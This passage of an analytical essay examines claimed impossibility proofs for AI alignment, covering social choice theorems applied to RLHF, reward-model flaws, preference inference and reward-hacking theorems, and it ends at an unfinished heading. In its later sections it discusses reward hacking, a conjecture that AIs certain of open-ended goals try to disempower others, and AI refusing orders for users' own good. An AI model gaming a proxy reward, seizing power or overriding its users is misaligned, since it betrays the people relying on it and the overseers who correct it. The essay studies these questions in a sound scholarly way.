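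The rankings in Mishra's example are not single-peaked, because each answer is somebody's last choice. If the answers could be placed on a line with everyone's preferences single-peaked, the middle one would be nobody's last choice. *Notes to Arrow's Theorem* (Morreau 2025) makes this point about Condorcet's version of the rankings. How often people's preferences about AI are single-peaked is an empirical question. Disagreements about a moral issue with several sides are less likely to fit on one line.

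People can also supply more information than a ranking. If an odd number of them grade each answer on a shared scale, such as "good", "acceptable" and "poor", a rule can rank answers by their median grade. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that this rule meets all the other conditions, adapted to grades. But if people may have very different standards for what counts as "good", a theorem closely related to Arrow's applies. Measuring how strongly each person feels isn't enough by itself either, because the rule must compare one person's strength of feeling with another's. In 1951, Arrow thought such comparisons made no sense. In a 2012 interview, he accepted that his theorem didn't cover grading.

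Most voting theorists give up independence instead. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) describes this as the general lesson of the research that followed Arrow. Giving up independence leaves many rules to choose from, and they can disagree. In one of the paper's examples, 4 voters rank three options ABC, 4 rank them ACB, 9 BCA, 4 CAB and 2 CBA, and three rules each put a different option first. The Borda count gives the collective ranking CBA. Instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first places, gives ABC. Ranked pairs, which drops the narrowest majority in the cycle, gives BCA.

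Without independence, people may gain by misreporting their preferences. Suppose the 45 percent in Mishra's example really rank the answers 2, 1, 3. If they report this truthfully, answer 1 beats answer 2 by 130 points to 120, but if they pretend to prefer answer 3 to answer 1, answer 2 wins.

An "irrelevant" option may be relevant. The political theorist Gerry Mackie objects that in the 2000 American presidential election, Arrow's independence condition would forbid using voters' opinions of Ralph Nader to decide between Al Gore and George W. Bush, even though Nader was also on the ballot.

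### No rule, or no unique rule?

Mishra makes two different claims about what Arrow's theorem shows. The first, in the main text, is that no rule meets all the conditions. The second, in the abstract and the policy discussion, is that there is no unique voting rule for aligning AI democratically. Developers could not align an AI democratically at all if no rule were acceptable, but if several are, they have to pick one and defend the choice.

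Arrow's theorem doesn't establish either claim about acceptable rules, since people may accept a rule that breaks one of the theorem's conditions. The example from Conitzer and colleagues supports the second claim without relying on a theorem. Mishra's advice that developers should disclose which voting rule they use, or agree on a common one, also fits the second claim better.

Mishra's statement of the theorem also omits condition 4, that every combination of rankings may occur. Without that condition, majority voting among people with single-peaked preferences would be a counterexample. The worked example also seems to swap the names of two voting rules when it says that plurality voting selects answer 1 and majority voting selects answer 2. Answer 2 has the most first-place votes, so it wins under plurality. Answer 1 wins a majority, by 55 percent to 45, if answer 3 drops out and its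 supporters' votes go to their second choice.

In a footnote, Mishra makes the better argument that a democratic rule must give everyone the same weight. If two people shared all the power, nobody would be a dictator in Arrow's sense, but few would call the process democratic. The Borda count gives everyone the same weight, so developers can meet this stronger demand once they give up independence.

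### What RLHF does with disagreement

RLHF comes close to meeting most of Arrow's conditions. A finite number of annotators compare many possible answers, and they may disagree in many ways. They usually report only which of two answers they prefer. Training then produces a reward model, a program that scores every answer, and the scores give a full ranking.

RLHF breaks the independence condition. The usual method uses the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that a person prefers answer a to answer b with probability e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b)), where r(a) and r(b) are the rewards of the two answers. Training adjusts the rewards to make the annotators' actual choices as likely as possible. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that the resulting rewards rank answers by their Borda count, which here means the average share of comparisons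 that an answer wins. The proof assumes that annotators compare all pairs equally often, that data is unlimited, and that the reward model can represent any set of rewards.

In Mishra's example, answer 2 wins 60 percent of its comparisons, answer 3 wins 47.5 percent and answer 1 wins 42.5 percent, so RLHF would train the AI to give answer 2. None of the annotators is a dictator, so Arrow's theorem doesn't rule out RLHF, but the condition that RLHF breaks matters in practice. If the developer had asked annotators to compare only answers 1 and 2, answer 1 would have had the higher reward, because 55 percent prefer it. So a company can change which answer wins by choosing which other answers to show annotators.

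Even a rule that treats everyone equally can serve some people badly. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American students on applying to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help students from poorer ones. RLHF would therefore train the chatbot to mention the grants less often. Suppose 80 percent of users lose one unit of utility when the chatbot mentions the grants and 20 percent gain 20 units. Mentioning the grants would then raise average utility by 3.2 units but lose four comparisons out of five.

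Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that if each comparison only reveals which answer somebody prefers, no method can always recover the order of average utilities, however many comparisons it uses. But they prove that standard training does rank answers by average utility, under mild assumptions, when people's deviations from the average behave like random noise that is equally large for every answer. The Pell Grant case does not meet this condition because the grants matter far more to some students than to others.

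They also tested what happens when the "voters" are two goals instead of two groups of people. In a dataset published by Anthropic, annotators chose the more helpful answer in half of the pairs and the less harmful answer in the other half. The researchers then tested reward models on pairs of answers to "jailbreak" prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A reward model trained only on the harmlessness data preferred the harmful answer 3.7 percent of the time, compared with 25.1 percent for one trained on both halves.

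Siththaranjan and colleagues then trained a model to estimate a range of scores for each answer, and judged answers by the low end of the range, which penalises those on which the data conflict. This method cut the rate to 13.4 percent, while accuracy at judging helpfulness fell only from 68.2 to 66.2 percent. Developers can therefore improve safety by changing how they aggregate conflicting feedback.

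### Failures that Arrow's theorem doesn't predict

The Borda count respects unanimity, ranking x above y whenever everyone prefers x, but RLHF may not. Real reward models can't represent every possible set of rewards, because they have to generalise from the answers annotators saw to answers they didn't. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies linear reward models, in which each answer has a list of numerical features and the reward is a weighted sum of them. It proves that the standard method of training these models sometimes ranks y above x even though everyone prefers x. The method can also fail to produce a ranking that a majority supports on every pair, even when a linear reward could produce it.

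*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) explains the failure with a single voter. Suppose this voter values an answer at half its first feature plus its second feature. Answer a has the features (1, 0), b has (0, 0) and c has (−0.01, 0.01), so they are worth 0.5, 0 and 0.005, and the voter prefers c to b. When a linear reward is fitted to the three comparisons, with the squares of its two weights required to add up to 1, the best weights are about 1 and 0.004, because a large weight on the first feature fits the two comparisons that a wins. These weights give c a reward of about −0.01, which ranks it below b even though the only voter prefers c.

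The restriction on the weights limits how much training can fit, and most of that capacity goes to the large differences. No explicit restriction is necessary when people disagree, because large rewards in either direction fit somebody's choices badly.

A more flexible reward model doesn't remove the problem completely. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that unanimity can still fail if the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree or a small neural network of fixed width. For each type of reward model, there is a set of answers that causes this failure, but as with the halting problem, a given set won't necessarily cause it in every model. For polynomials of degree d, their example uses d(d + 1) + 2 answers, which is 8 for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10.

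Developers can also change the rule or the data. Ge and colleagues describe a rule that fills the ranking from the top. At each place it chooses, from the answers that a linear reward could put there, the one that wins the most majority votes against other answers. It never puts an answer below one that everybody considers worse, so it respects unanimity. It also finds the ranking that a majority supports on every pair, when a linear reward can produce it. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) offers another algorithm that breaks these two conditions less often than standard training does. Hollender and Kraiczy show that standard training with linear rewards respects unanimity under idealised conditions, in which the comparisons cover all directions in feature space evenly and the differences between answers are equally large. The failures of unanimity come from the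 limited form of the reward model, not from Arrow's theorem. The failure to find the majority-supported ranking would remain even if the reward model could represent any set of rewards, because the Borda count itself can miss that ranking.

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure people's potential loss as the average utility of the best possible policy divided by that of the policy the method learns. They call the largest possible value of this ratio the method's distortion. Utilities run from 0 to 1, and a number β describes how reliably people choose the answer they value more. With β = 5, someone who values one answer at 1 and another at 0 picks the first 99.3 percent of the time.

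If each person makes only one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least (β/2)(1 + e^−β)/(1 − e^−β), no matter how many people take part. For β = 5 this is about 2.5, so for some populations the best answer would be worth about two and a half times as much, on average, as what the method gives them. This happens because a comparison contains too little information about how much somebody cares.

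For large β, RLHF's distortion is at least about β, or twice this minimum. When developers also keep the trained model close to the original one, as they usually do, the distortion can grow exponentially with β. It has no upper limit if the two answers in a pair are not independent draws. These are worst cases, and they are weak evidence of how much utility deployed chatbots lose.

Another method, Nash learning from human feedback, achieves the minimum. It looks for a lottery over answers that no other lottery beats on average in pairwise comparisons. In Mishra's example, it would give answer 1 50 percent of the time, answer 2 40 percent of the time and answer 3 10 percent of the time. Against this lottery, each of the three answers wins exactly as often as it loses. Majority voting can produce a lottery here even though the cycle prevents it from producing a ranking.

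### Sen's theorem and individual rights

Mishra bases the stronger conclusion, that universal alignment is impossible, mainly on a theorem Sen published in 1970. Sen proved that no rule for choosing one or more options for a group can meet three conditions at once. The rule must work for every combination of preferences. It must never choose an option if there is another option that everyone prefers. At least two people must each have a right over at least one pair of options, meaning that the rule never chooses whichever of the two that person likes less.

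Sen's example concerns two people, Prude and Lewd, and a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel once notorious for its sex scenes. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than have Lewd read it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it. Prude has a right to decide between reading it himself and nobody reading it, which rules out Prude reading it. Lewd has a similar right, which rules out nobody reading it. That leaves Lewd reading it, but both of them prefer that Prude read it, so all three options are ruled out.

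Sen's theorem doesn't require a full ranking or independence, so several of the ways around Arrow's theorem don't work here. But the impossibility disappears if any one of its own conditions is dropped. A rule that respects only the two rights always leaves at least one option, and here it gives the book to Lewd. A rule that respects only unanimity could give it to Prude. If Prude and Lewd each cared only about their own reading, the two rights and unanimity would not conflict.

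In Mishra's version, two annotators rank three statements about a political party. Output 1 is that the party is fascist, output 2 that it is not, and output 3 that the matter is complicated. Annotator A ranks them 3, 1, 2 and B ranks them 2, 3, 1. According to Mishra, respect for individual rights puts 3 above 1 and 2 above 3, and this conflicts with unanimity.

The example as printed contains no conflict. A and B agree only in preferring 3 to 1, and the order 2, 3, 1 respects that preference and both rights, so the AI can choose output 2. To match Sen's example, B would have to rank the outputs 1, 2, 3. Both annotators would then prefer 1 to 2, and every output would be ruled out. But B would then most want the AI to call the party fascist, which contradicts Mishra's description of B as strongly opposed to that claim. What an AI tells everyone about a political party is also a poor example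 of a private matter. Sen's theorem still holds, because the mistake is only in the illustration.

Mishra also concludes that any AI built with RLHF will be misaligned with every user in some respect. That doesn't follow, because the theorem only proves that, for any given rule, some combination of preferences causes a problem. If all users wanted the same thing, an AI could give it to them.

The theorem also applies to human decision-makers, so an AI librarian in charge of the book would face the same choice as a human one. Giving the book to Lewd respects both readers' rights, and many people would consider that good behaviour even though both readers would have preferred another outcome. An AI that can't satisfy everyone's wishes about what others read may still be aligned with a sensible target, such as letting people choose their own reading.

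### Does everyone need the same answer?

Arrow's theorem matters most when everyone has to live with one collective decision. Many of the things people ask of an AI don't require one. For example, an AI can give short answers to a user who likes them and long answers to someone else.

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) gives an example in which half of all users value one answer at 1 and another at 0, and the other half have the opposite values. Any policy that treats all users alike has an average utility of 1/2. A policy that can tell the two groups apart can give each user the answer they prefer, for an average of 1.

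A chatbot may know something about its users from their settings and earlier conversations, but people belong to many overlapping groups. Brodkey and colleagues describe a method that learns one policy for all these groups from a single comparison per person. The policy's distortion for every group approaches the best that Gölz and colleagues had proved possible for the population as a whole. In an experiment based on people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-off group's average distortion was 1.08 with this method and 1.28 with Nash learning. A distortion of 1 would mean that the group did as well as with the best single lottery for its members.

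Mishra also recommends AI systems that serve particular groups, arguing that universal alignment is impossible. A more direct reason, from the example by Brodkey and colleagues, is that users with different tastes are better off with different answers.

Even when all users share one system, it doesn't have to give each question one fixed answer. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that an AI could vary its answers to a controversial question, or combine several in one response so that users see more than one side.

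Some decisions do have to be the same for all users. Whether an AI should help someone build a weapon can't depend only on what the user wants, because other people could get hurt. Developers sometimes settle such matters with a written list of principles, and Hollender and Kraiczy treat each principle as a voter. It is doubtful whether Arrow's theorem applies to such voters. The philosopher Susan Hurley argued that a moral criterion, unlike a person, can rank a given set of options in only one way, so a method of weighing criteria doesn't have to work for every combination of rankings. The principles may still conflict, as principles do in the impossibility theorems of population ethics.

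A defender of the impossibility thesis could go further and cite political theorists who, following William Riker, hold that Arrow's theorem makes "the will of the people" an incoherent idea. If they are right, there may be no fact about what humanity wants, and so no collective will for an AI to be aligned with. That is a good objection to a company that claims to have discovered humanity's values by collecting votes, since another reasonable voting rule might have produced a different result.

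Alignment only requires a stated target, and a target set by a Borda count or an act of parliament is as definite as one written by one person. People can still object to the rule that produced the target, as they do with elections. Arrow's theorem guarantees that such a rule will lack at least one attractive property. Whether the missing property matters depends on the decision, and people who care about different properties may never agree on the best rule.

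## Is there a proof that human values cannot be specified or learned?

Even if an AI served only one person, its developers would have to specify that person's values or find a way for the AI to learn them. Philosophers and computer scientists have proved theorems about both tasks, and about what can happen when an AI pursues a goal that is only nearly right.

### A cycle in population ethics

Many AI systems use an objective function, which gives every outcome a score. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that systems making high-stakes decisions about human lives should not use one. The argument relies on population ethics, the branch of philosophy that compares populations of different sizes and levels of welfare. Eckersley is less concerned about Arrow's theorem, because some of its conditions may not apply to AI.

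One of the theorems comes from the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius. No ranking of populations meets all four of these conditions, other things being equal:

1. Quality: there is a population in which everyone has the same very high welfare that is at least as good as any population, however large, in which everyone's life is barely worth living.
2. Inequality aversion: take any high, middle and low levels of welfare, and any group at the high level. If enough people at the low level join the group, it would be at least as good for everyone to be at the middle level instead.
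3. Egalitarian dominance: if two populations are the same size, and everyone in the first has the same welfare and is better off than everyone in the second, the first is better.
4. Dominance addition: making everyone better off and adding people whose lives are worth living doesn't make a population worse.

Four populations show the conflict:

| Population | Members |
|---|---|
| A | 1,000 people with welfare 100 |
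| A+ | 1,000 people with welfare 101 and 99,000 with welfare 1 |
| B | 100,000 people with welfare 2 |
| C | 100,000 people with welfare 3 |

Suppose A is a population of the kind the quality condition guarantees, welfare of 3 or less counts as very low, and 99,000 extra people are enough for inequality aversion to apply. Then A is at least as good as C (quality), C is better than B (egalitarian dominance), and B is at least as good as A+ (inequality aversion). So A is better than A+. But everyone in A is better off in A+, and the extra people have lives worth living, so by dominance addition A+ is not worse than A.

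All four conditions are necessary. Ranking populations by total welfare breaks only the quality condition, since C has a total of 300,000 and A only 100,000. Ranking by average welfare breaks only dominance addition, because the average falls from 100 in A to 2 in A+. Ranking by the best-off member breaks only inequality aversion, and calling all populations equally good breaks only egalitarian dominance. So consistent rankings exist, but each one contradicts something many people find obvious.

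Some philosophers accept such a ranking and its consequences. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build one into an AI while there is no consensus about which condition to reject. Learning the objective from people doesn't avoid the problem if the result is still a complete ranking of outcomes.

### What uncertainty gives up

Eckersley proposes that an AI should be able to treat two outcomes as incomparable. This gives up totality, the requirement that for any two outcomes, one is at least as good as the other. It keeps transitivity, the rule that if x is at least as good as y and y is at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z.

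However, the argument about the four populations never uses totality, so the remedy weakens the conditions as well as giving up totality. Eckersley counts a condition as "uncertainly satisfied" if the AI calls two populations incomparable where the condition would rank them. At least two steps of the cycle must become uncertain. If only one did, the remaining steps would, by transitivity, still rank its two populations in the opposite order to the one the condition requires.

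A theory with a vague "neutral level" shows how this can work. In such a theory, adding a person improves a population only if that person's welfare is above the neutral level, which lies somewhere between 0 and 10. A population's score is the sum of the amounts by which its members' welfare is above or below that level. One population is at least as good as another only if its score is at least as high for every level in the range. C beats A by 300,000 to 100,000 if the level is 0, but A beats C by 90,000 to −700,000 if it is 10, so the two are incomparable. A and A+ are also incomparable. C is still better than B, and B is exactly as good as A+, so there is no cycle. Eckersley mentions a theory of this kind by the philosopher John Broome as a plausible example.

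An AI could instead assign probabilities to different complete rankings. Every complete ranking breaks at least one of the four conditions, so the four probabilities of being broken must add up to at least 100 percent, and at least one must be 25 percent or more. Eckersley proves more generally that, for a cycle of n steps, at least one condition has at least a 1/n chance of being broken.

The AI still has to act. Eckersley suggests that it could ask people, look for a clearly better option, choose at random or do nothing, but admits that none of these is ideal. Doing nothing also has consequences, for example when a system has to allocate doctors' time.

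The theorem applies equally to people, and Eckersley points out that it covers measures public bodies already use, such as the "quality-adjusted life years" that Britain's National Health Service uses to compare treatments. The theorem proves that no AI can respect all four convictions, but an AI can have an acceptable target that departs from one of them, and a target such as "follow this user's instructions" doesn't rank populations at all. Eckersley concludes that high-stakes systems should sometimes be uncertain about the best action, and conjectures that powerful AIs that are certain of an open-ended objective will almost always try to disempower others.

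### Goals and mistakes

Since people find their values hard to state, researchers have tried to infer them from behaviour, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. People make mistakes, though, so an AI that learns from their choices has to work out which choices reflect what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that an AI cannot work this out from behaviour alone.

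"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" describes a person as a reward function, which states how much the person values each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns those values into choices. The planner includes all the person's biases and errors. An observer sees only the resulting policy, meaning what the person does in every situation. For any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that turns that reward function into that policy.

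Suppose Ana always chooses tea over coffee. At least three explanations fit:

| Explanation | Value of tea | Value of coffee | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | −1 | Chooses the more valuable drink |
| Perverse | −1 | 1 | Chooses the less valuable drink |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Chooses tea whatever its value |

An AI that accepts the first explanation will bring Ana tea, and one that accepts the second will bring her coffee. Watching her longer doesn't help, because if she switches to coffee in the evening, a perverse Ana with the opposite values would switch too. The wrong drink is worth 2 units less to Ana than the right one, so an AI that tosses a coin loses 1 unit on average, whichever explanation is true. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general theorem that if an AI knows nothing about the true reward, then whatever it does, there is some reward for which its loss is at least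 half the worst possible.

Scientists usually deal with far-fetched hypotheses by preferring simpler ones, which is a good reason to believe that emeralds are green and not "grue". That preference doesn't help here, because the perverse explanation is almost as simple as the rational one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest program that produces it, and the perverse explanation needs only two more minus signs.

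An even simpler explanation is that people are perfectly rational and whatever they do is exactly what they want. A realistic account has to describe their biases in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the realistic account is therefore more complex than the wrong ones, although this part of their argument is informal. The measure of complexity also depends on the programming language, and they assume a "reasonable" one.

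### What has to be assumed

The theorem holds only if the observer assumes nothing about the planner. Even a very weak assumption removes the ambiguity in Ana's case. If the observer assumes that Ana chooses the drink she values more more often than not, and she chooses tea more often, then she must value tea more.

Developers already make a stronger assumption of this kind. The Bradley–Terry model used in RLHF assumes that people usually choose the better answer and that the frequency of their choices shows how much better it is. If Ana chose tea over coffee 73 percent of the time, the model would give tea a reward about 1 unit higher. A reversed formula, which assumes that people usually choose the worse option, would fit the same data and put coffee 1 unit ahead. The data therefore determine the size of the gap but not which drink is better, which depends on the assumption.

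Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions" and write that their result is "no reason for despair". They hope that an AI that started with a few of these assumptions could infer the rest from enough data. People constantly judge what others want and when others are being irrational, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observation.

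Treating all mistakes as random noise doesn't work for people who keep making the same mistake. If Ana smokes every day and regrets it, this approach implies that she wants to smoke. As Armstrong and Mindermann report, Evans and colleagues (2015) inferred people's preferences together with specific biases, such as short-sighted planning. A 2019 conference submission describes an attempt to learn the planner itself, starting from a nearly rational one and adjusting it to fit someone who makes systematic errors. Each method works only as well as its assumptions describe the people it learns from.

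### When is an imperfect goal safe?

Even with good assumptions, developers will end up with a proxy, meaning an approximation of the true reward they care about. Reward hacking occurs when an AI does well by the proxy and badly by the true reward, as the CoastRunners agent did when it circled for points. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) ask which proxies make this impossible. They call a pair of rewards hackable if the two rewards rank some pair of policies in opposite orders.

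Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each clean room has a true value of 1 point. If the proxy gives a point for the attic and nothing for the other rooms, it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, so the pair is hackable. If the proxy gives a point each for the attic and the bedroom, the pair is unhackable, because overlooking one room is never enough to reverse the true order.

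That holds only if the robot never chooses at random which rooms to clean. Suppose it cleans the attic with probability one half and cleans nothing else. Its expected reward is then half a point under both the proxy and the true reward. Cleaning only the kitchen earns 0 points under the proxy and 1 point under the true reward. Switching from cleaning the kitchen to sometimes cleaning the attic therefore raises the proxy reward but lowers the true one, so the same two rewards are now hackable.

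Skalse and colleagues prove that if an agent may use any stochastic policy, meaning one that can choose actions at random with any probabilities, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives all policies the same value. Their abstract mentions only the second exception.

The reason is geometric. A policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation. Unless two such sums always rise and fall together, some small change in behaviour raises one and lowers the other. An agent that can freely adjust the probabilities of its actions can make that change. Language models fit this premise fairly well because they sample words from a probability distribution. The theorem still applies to agents that act almost deterministically or use only nearly optimal policies.

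Skalse and colleagues then replace this premise with a finite set of policies, such as those of an agent that never acts at random in a finite environment. They prove that in this case every reward has an unhackable partner that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) points out that this theorem needs another, unlisted premise, because it fails if the frequencies with which the policies take each action all lie on a single line. For example, if a robot has only two policies and the true reward ranks one higher, any other reward must rank them the same way (and be equivalent), the opposite way (and be hackable) or equally (and be constant across them). The paper proves that the extra premise is necessary and treats its omission as a minor oversight.

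A finite set of policies does not guarantee safety. The proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable even if the robot never acts at random, and the theorem shows only that some better proxy exists. But a hackable proxy can be harmless in practice, because the definition counts even the smallest reversal, including one that no training process would ever find. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". They recommend limiting an agent's policies, limiting how hard it optimises, or looking for methods that don't optimise a reward.

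### Limits on the harm

Later papers study how much true reward an AI can lose by optimising an imperfect proxy. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) starts from a base policy, such as ordinary human driving, under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated. In its traffic example, average speed is a proxy for short commutes. The paper defines reward hacking as optimising the proxy in a way that makes the true reward lower than under the base policy.

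They prove a lower limit on the change in true reward, which depends on how far the new policy departs from the base policy. Rescale both rewards so that each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the base policy, and let r be their correlation. If the new policy raises the proxy by G, it raises the true reward by at least

(G − √((1 − r²)χ²)) / r,

where χ² (chi-squared) measures how much the frequencies of situations and actions have changed. With r = 0.8, G = 0.9 and χ² = 1, the true reward rises by at least 0.375. If harder optimisation raises G to 2 but χ² to 25, the formula gives −1.25, so the true reward may have fallen. Developers can therefore subtract a penalty for χ² during training. In experiments on traffic, pandemic policy, blood glucose and RLHF, penalising changes in these frequencies improved the true reward over the base policy.

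*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses the same definition and proves that, under its own conditions, optimising a proxy repaired with feedback yields at least as much true reward as a reference policy. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) instead trains an AI against a set of proxies that correlate well enough with the true reward.

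Developers can also limit the effect of proxy errors after a model is trained. They sometimes generate n answers and use the one with the highest proxy score. The more answers they generate, the more likely they are to pick one that the proxy overrates. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) proves that if the proxy's errors follow a bell curve, the expected error of the chosen answer grows without limit as n rises. With a less greedy selection method, the expected error approaches s²/σ, where s is the standard deviation of the errors and σ is a setting of the method. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under quite general conditions, the true reward changes direction at most once as optimisation gets stronger. If it rises at first, developers can look for a single peak and stop there.

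All these guarantees compare the AI with some starting point or limit how hard it optimises. Without such limits, a tiny error can be disastrous. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) considers an AI whose values differ noticeably from people's in only a small fraction of possible states of the world. Cross and colleagues prove that, however small that fraction is, it can include the state people consider worst, and the AI can give that state its highest score. An AI that optimises without limit will then try to bring that state about. They stress that they prove only that such values exist, not that training is likely to produce them, and they call their example "not particularly natural".

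One suggestion is to use quantilizers, which choose at random from the best-scoring fraction of options instead of taking the best one. If a random option has a one in a million chance of falling in the spike, choosing at random from the top 1 percent raises this to at most one in 10,000. The drawback is that the AI also gives up its best ideas.

### How much would an AI need to be told?

A defender of the impossibility thesis can object that people want advanced AI because it might find solutions far beyond ordinary behaviour. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that an extremely capable AI with a fixed objective about outcomes will tend to cause a catastrophe unless its designers supply a prohibitive amount of information.

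The theorem gives a minimum number of bits that the objective must contain about the designers' true preferences. This minimum is the product of two factors. The first grows as safe outcomes become rarer, and the second is 1/p, where p is the highest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable AI could bring about any particular outcome. The designers don't know in advance which outcomes will be achievable, so they need to identify many safe ones.

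The minimum number of bits depends on the numbers assumed. Rewards in this model run from −1 to 1. If the safety threshold is 0.5, the benchmark for pursuing an arbitrary goal is 0.001, and p is one in a billion, the minimum is about 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte, which is no obstacle. Marklund and colleagues get a prohibitive amount by supposing that specifying a single outcome might take terabytes and that designers might need to specify millions or billions of outcomes.

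The theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. Marklund and colleagues partly relax this assumption by grouping similar outcomes, but learning about one group still reveals nothing about another. Human preferences seem to be much more connected than that. Somebody who objects to one massacre will object to others, and a designer can state the general principle without listing every massacre.

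Marklund and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition, an imperfect objective based on even a little information can improve on the starting point, as long as the AI optimises it gently enough. They also suggest letting the AI keep learning people's preferences as it acts, which their theorem about fixed objectives doesn't cover.

### Whose assumptions?

The added assumptions are value judgements, and people dispute them. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour differently. In another study, people disagreed about which choices in a well-known puzzle about risk were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing arguments. One observer may see Ana's smoking as weakness of will and another as a reasonable preference for pleasure over a longer life, so an AI that adopts either view makes a disputed value judgement.

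Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, broadens this objection by arguing that human values conflict and change over time, and that AI may change them too. Some writers would therefore align AI with principles that come from a fair process. Großmann finds this more plausible than assuming one correct set of values, but replies that it only moves the problem to defining a fair process.

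This is a good objection to anyone who claims to have found a neutral way of reading people's values from data. But some assumptions are less doubtful than others. Hardly anyone believes people want the opposite of everything they choose, and ruling that out removes the most extreme ambiguity in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. Großmann also accepts that narrow, well-specified objectives are achievable under restricted conditions.

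The harder cases resemble ones that doctors and families already face. An AI could ask Ana whether she wants to stop smoking. If she says yes but then lights another cigarette, it has to decide whether her words or her actions are better evidence of what she wants. The AI can't settle this by observing her further, but Ana can have a say in which assumption it uses.

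## Is there a proof that advanced AI as such is uncontrollable?

The theorems about checking programs and learning values each concern one part of alignment. Some writers claim more broadly that people cannot control an AI much more intelligent than they are, however they build it. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who co-wrote the survey of impossibility results with Brcic, argues for this in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) and in a later book, *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable*. In the abstract of the 2020 paper, he claims only that people can't "fully" control advanced AI, and he keeps that word in the journal version, *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022).

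### Four kinds of control

Yampolskiy distinguishes four kinds of control by what a self-driving car does when its passenger says "Please stop the car!" Under explicit control, it takes the order literally and stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway. Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe place. Under aligned control, it guesses why the passenger wants to stop, perhaps to find a toilet, and drives to the next rest stop. Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for orders, and might take the passenger to a gym because it has concluded that exercise would do them good.

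Yampolskiy finds all four wanting. Delegated control leaves the AI in charge, and explicit control supposedly leads to a contradiction:

1. People have explicit control of an AI only if it carries out every order they give it.
2. "Disobey!" is an order.
3. If the AI obeys this order, it has disobeyed it, and if it disobeys, it has obeyed.
4. So no AI can carry out the order, and nobody has explicit control of any AI.

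Step 3 works only if "Disobey!" means "disobey this very order". An order normally divides all possible behaviour into behaviour that carries it out and behaviour that doesn't. "Stop the car" does this, and so does "draw a four-sided triangle", although no behaviour carries it out. "Disobey this order" doesn't, because any behaviour would have to carry it out exactly when it didn't.

The conclusion therefore depends on step 1, which requires the AI to obey every grammatical imperative sentence. If control requires only that the AI carry out orders that something could carry out, the argument fails. For example, a lamp that responds to "on" and "off" can't carry out "Disobey!" either, but its owner still controls it. None of the four steps involves intelligence, so they apply equally to lamps, dogs and soldiers.

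*The Impossibility of AI Containment* (Haider, 2024) repeats the argument and compares the order "disobey this order" to the unprovable sentences in Gödel's theorem. But a Gödel sentence is a definite statement about whole numbers that is true if the theory is consistent. The order has no comparable content for an AI to get wrong.

Conflicting orders are a more practical problem. Suppose a user says "ignore all my later orders" and an hour later says "stop". An AI could carry out either order alone but not both, so it can't always obey every order, even if each one looks sensible. Any workable definition of control therefore excludes some orders, and designers need a rule for choosing which to follow. If the AI follows the latest order, the user can't give up control by accident, which is probably what most people would want.

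Yampolskiy also argues that an AI aligned with people's values will sometimes refuse their orders for their own good. In *There is no Proof that AI can be Controlled*, the publisher's announcement of his book, he concludes that humanity is "either protected or respected, but not both". This conflict arises when somebody orders something that would hurt them, but not when they ask for a translation. Designers can decide in advance how to settle it, for example by making the AI warn its user once and then obey unless other people would get hurt. Some people will dislike any such rule, but an AI that follows it meets a stated target.

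The announcement also makes a much stronger claim, that less intelligent agents can't permanently control more intelligent ones because "no such design is possible". The argument from "Disobey!" doesn't support this, since it applies regardless of who is more intelligent. As a general law about intelligence, the claim also has exceptions. *Toxoplasma*, a single-celled parasite, makes infected rats lose their fear of the smell of cats, which helps it get into its next host. This doesn't show that people could control a superintelligence, since rats are not superintelligent and the parasite has no plan, but it does show that the claim needs an argument specific to AI.

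### Do many limits add up to one proof?

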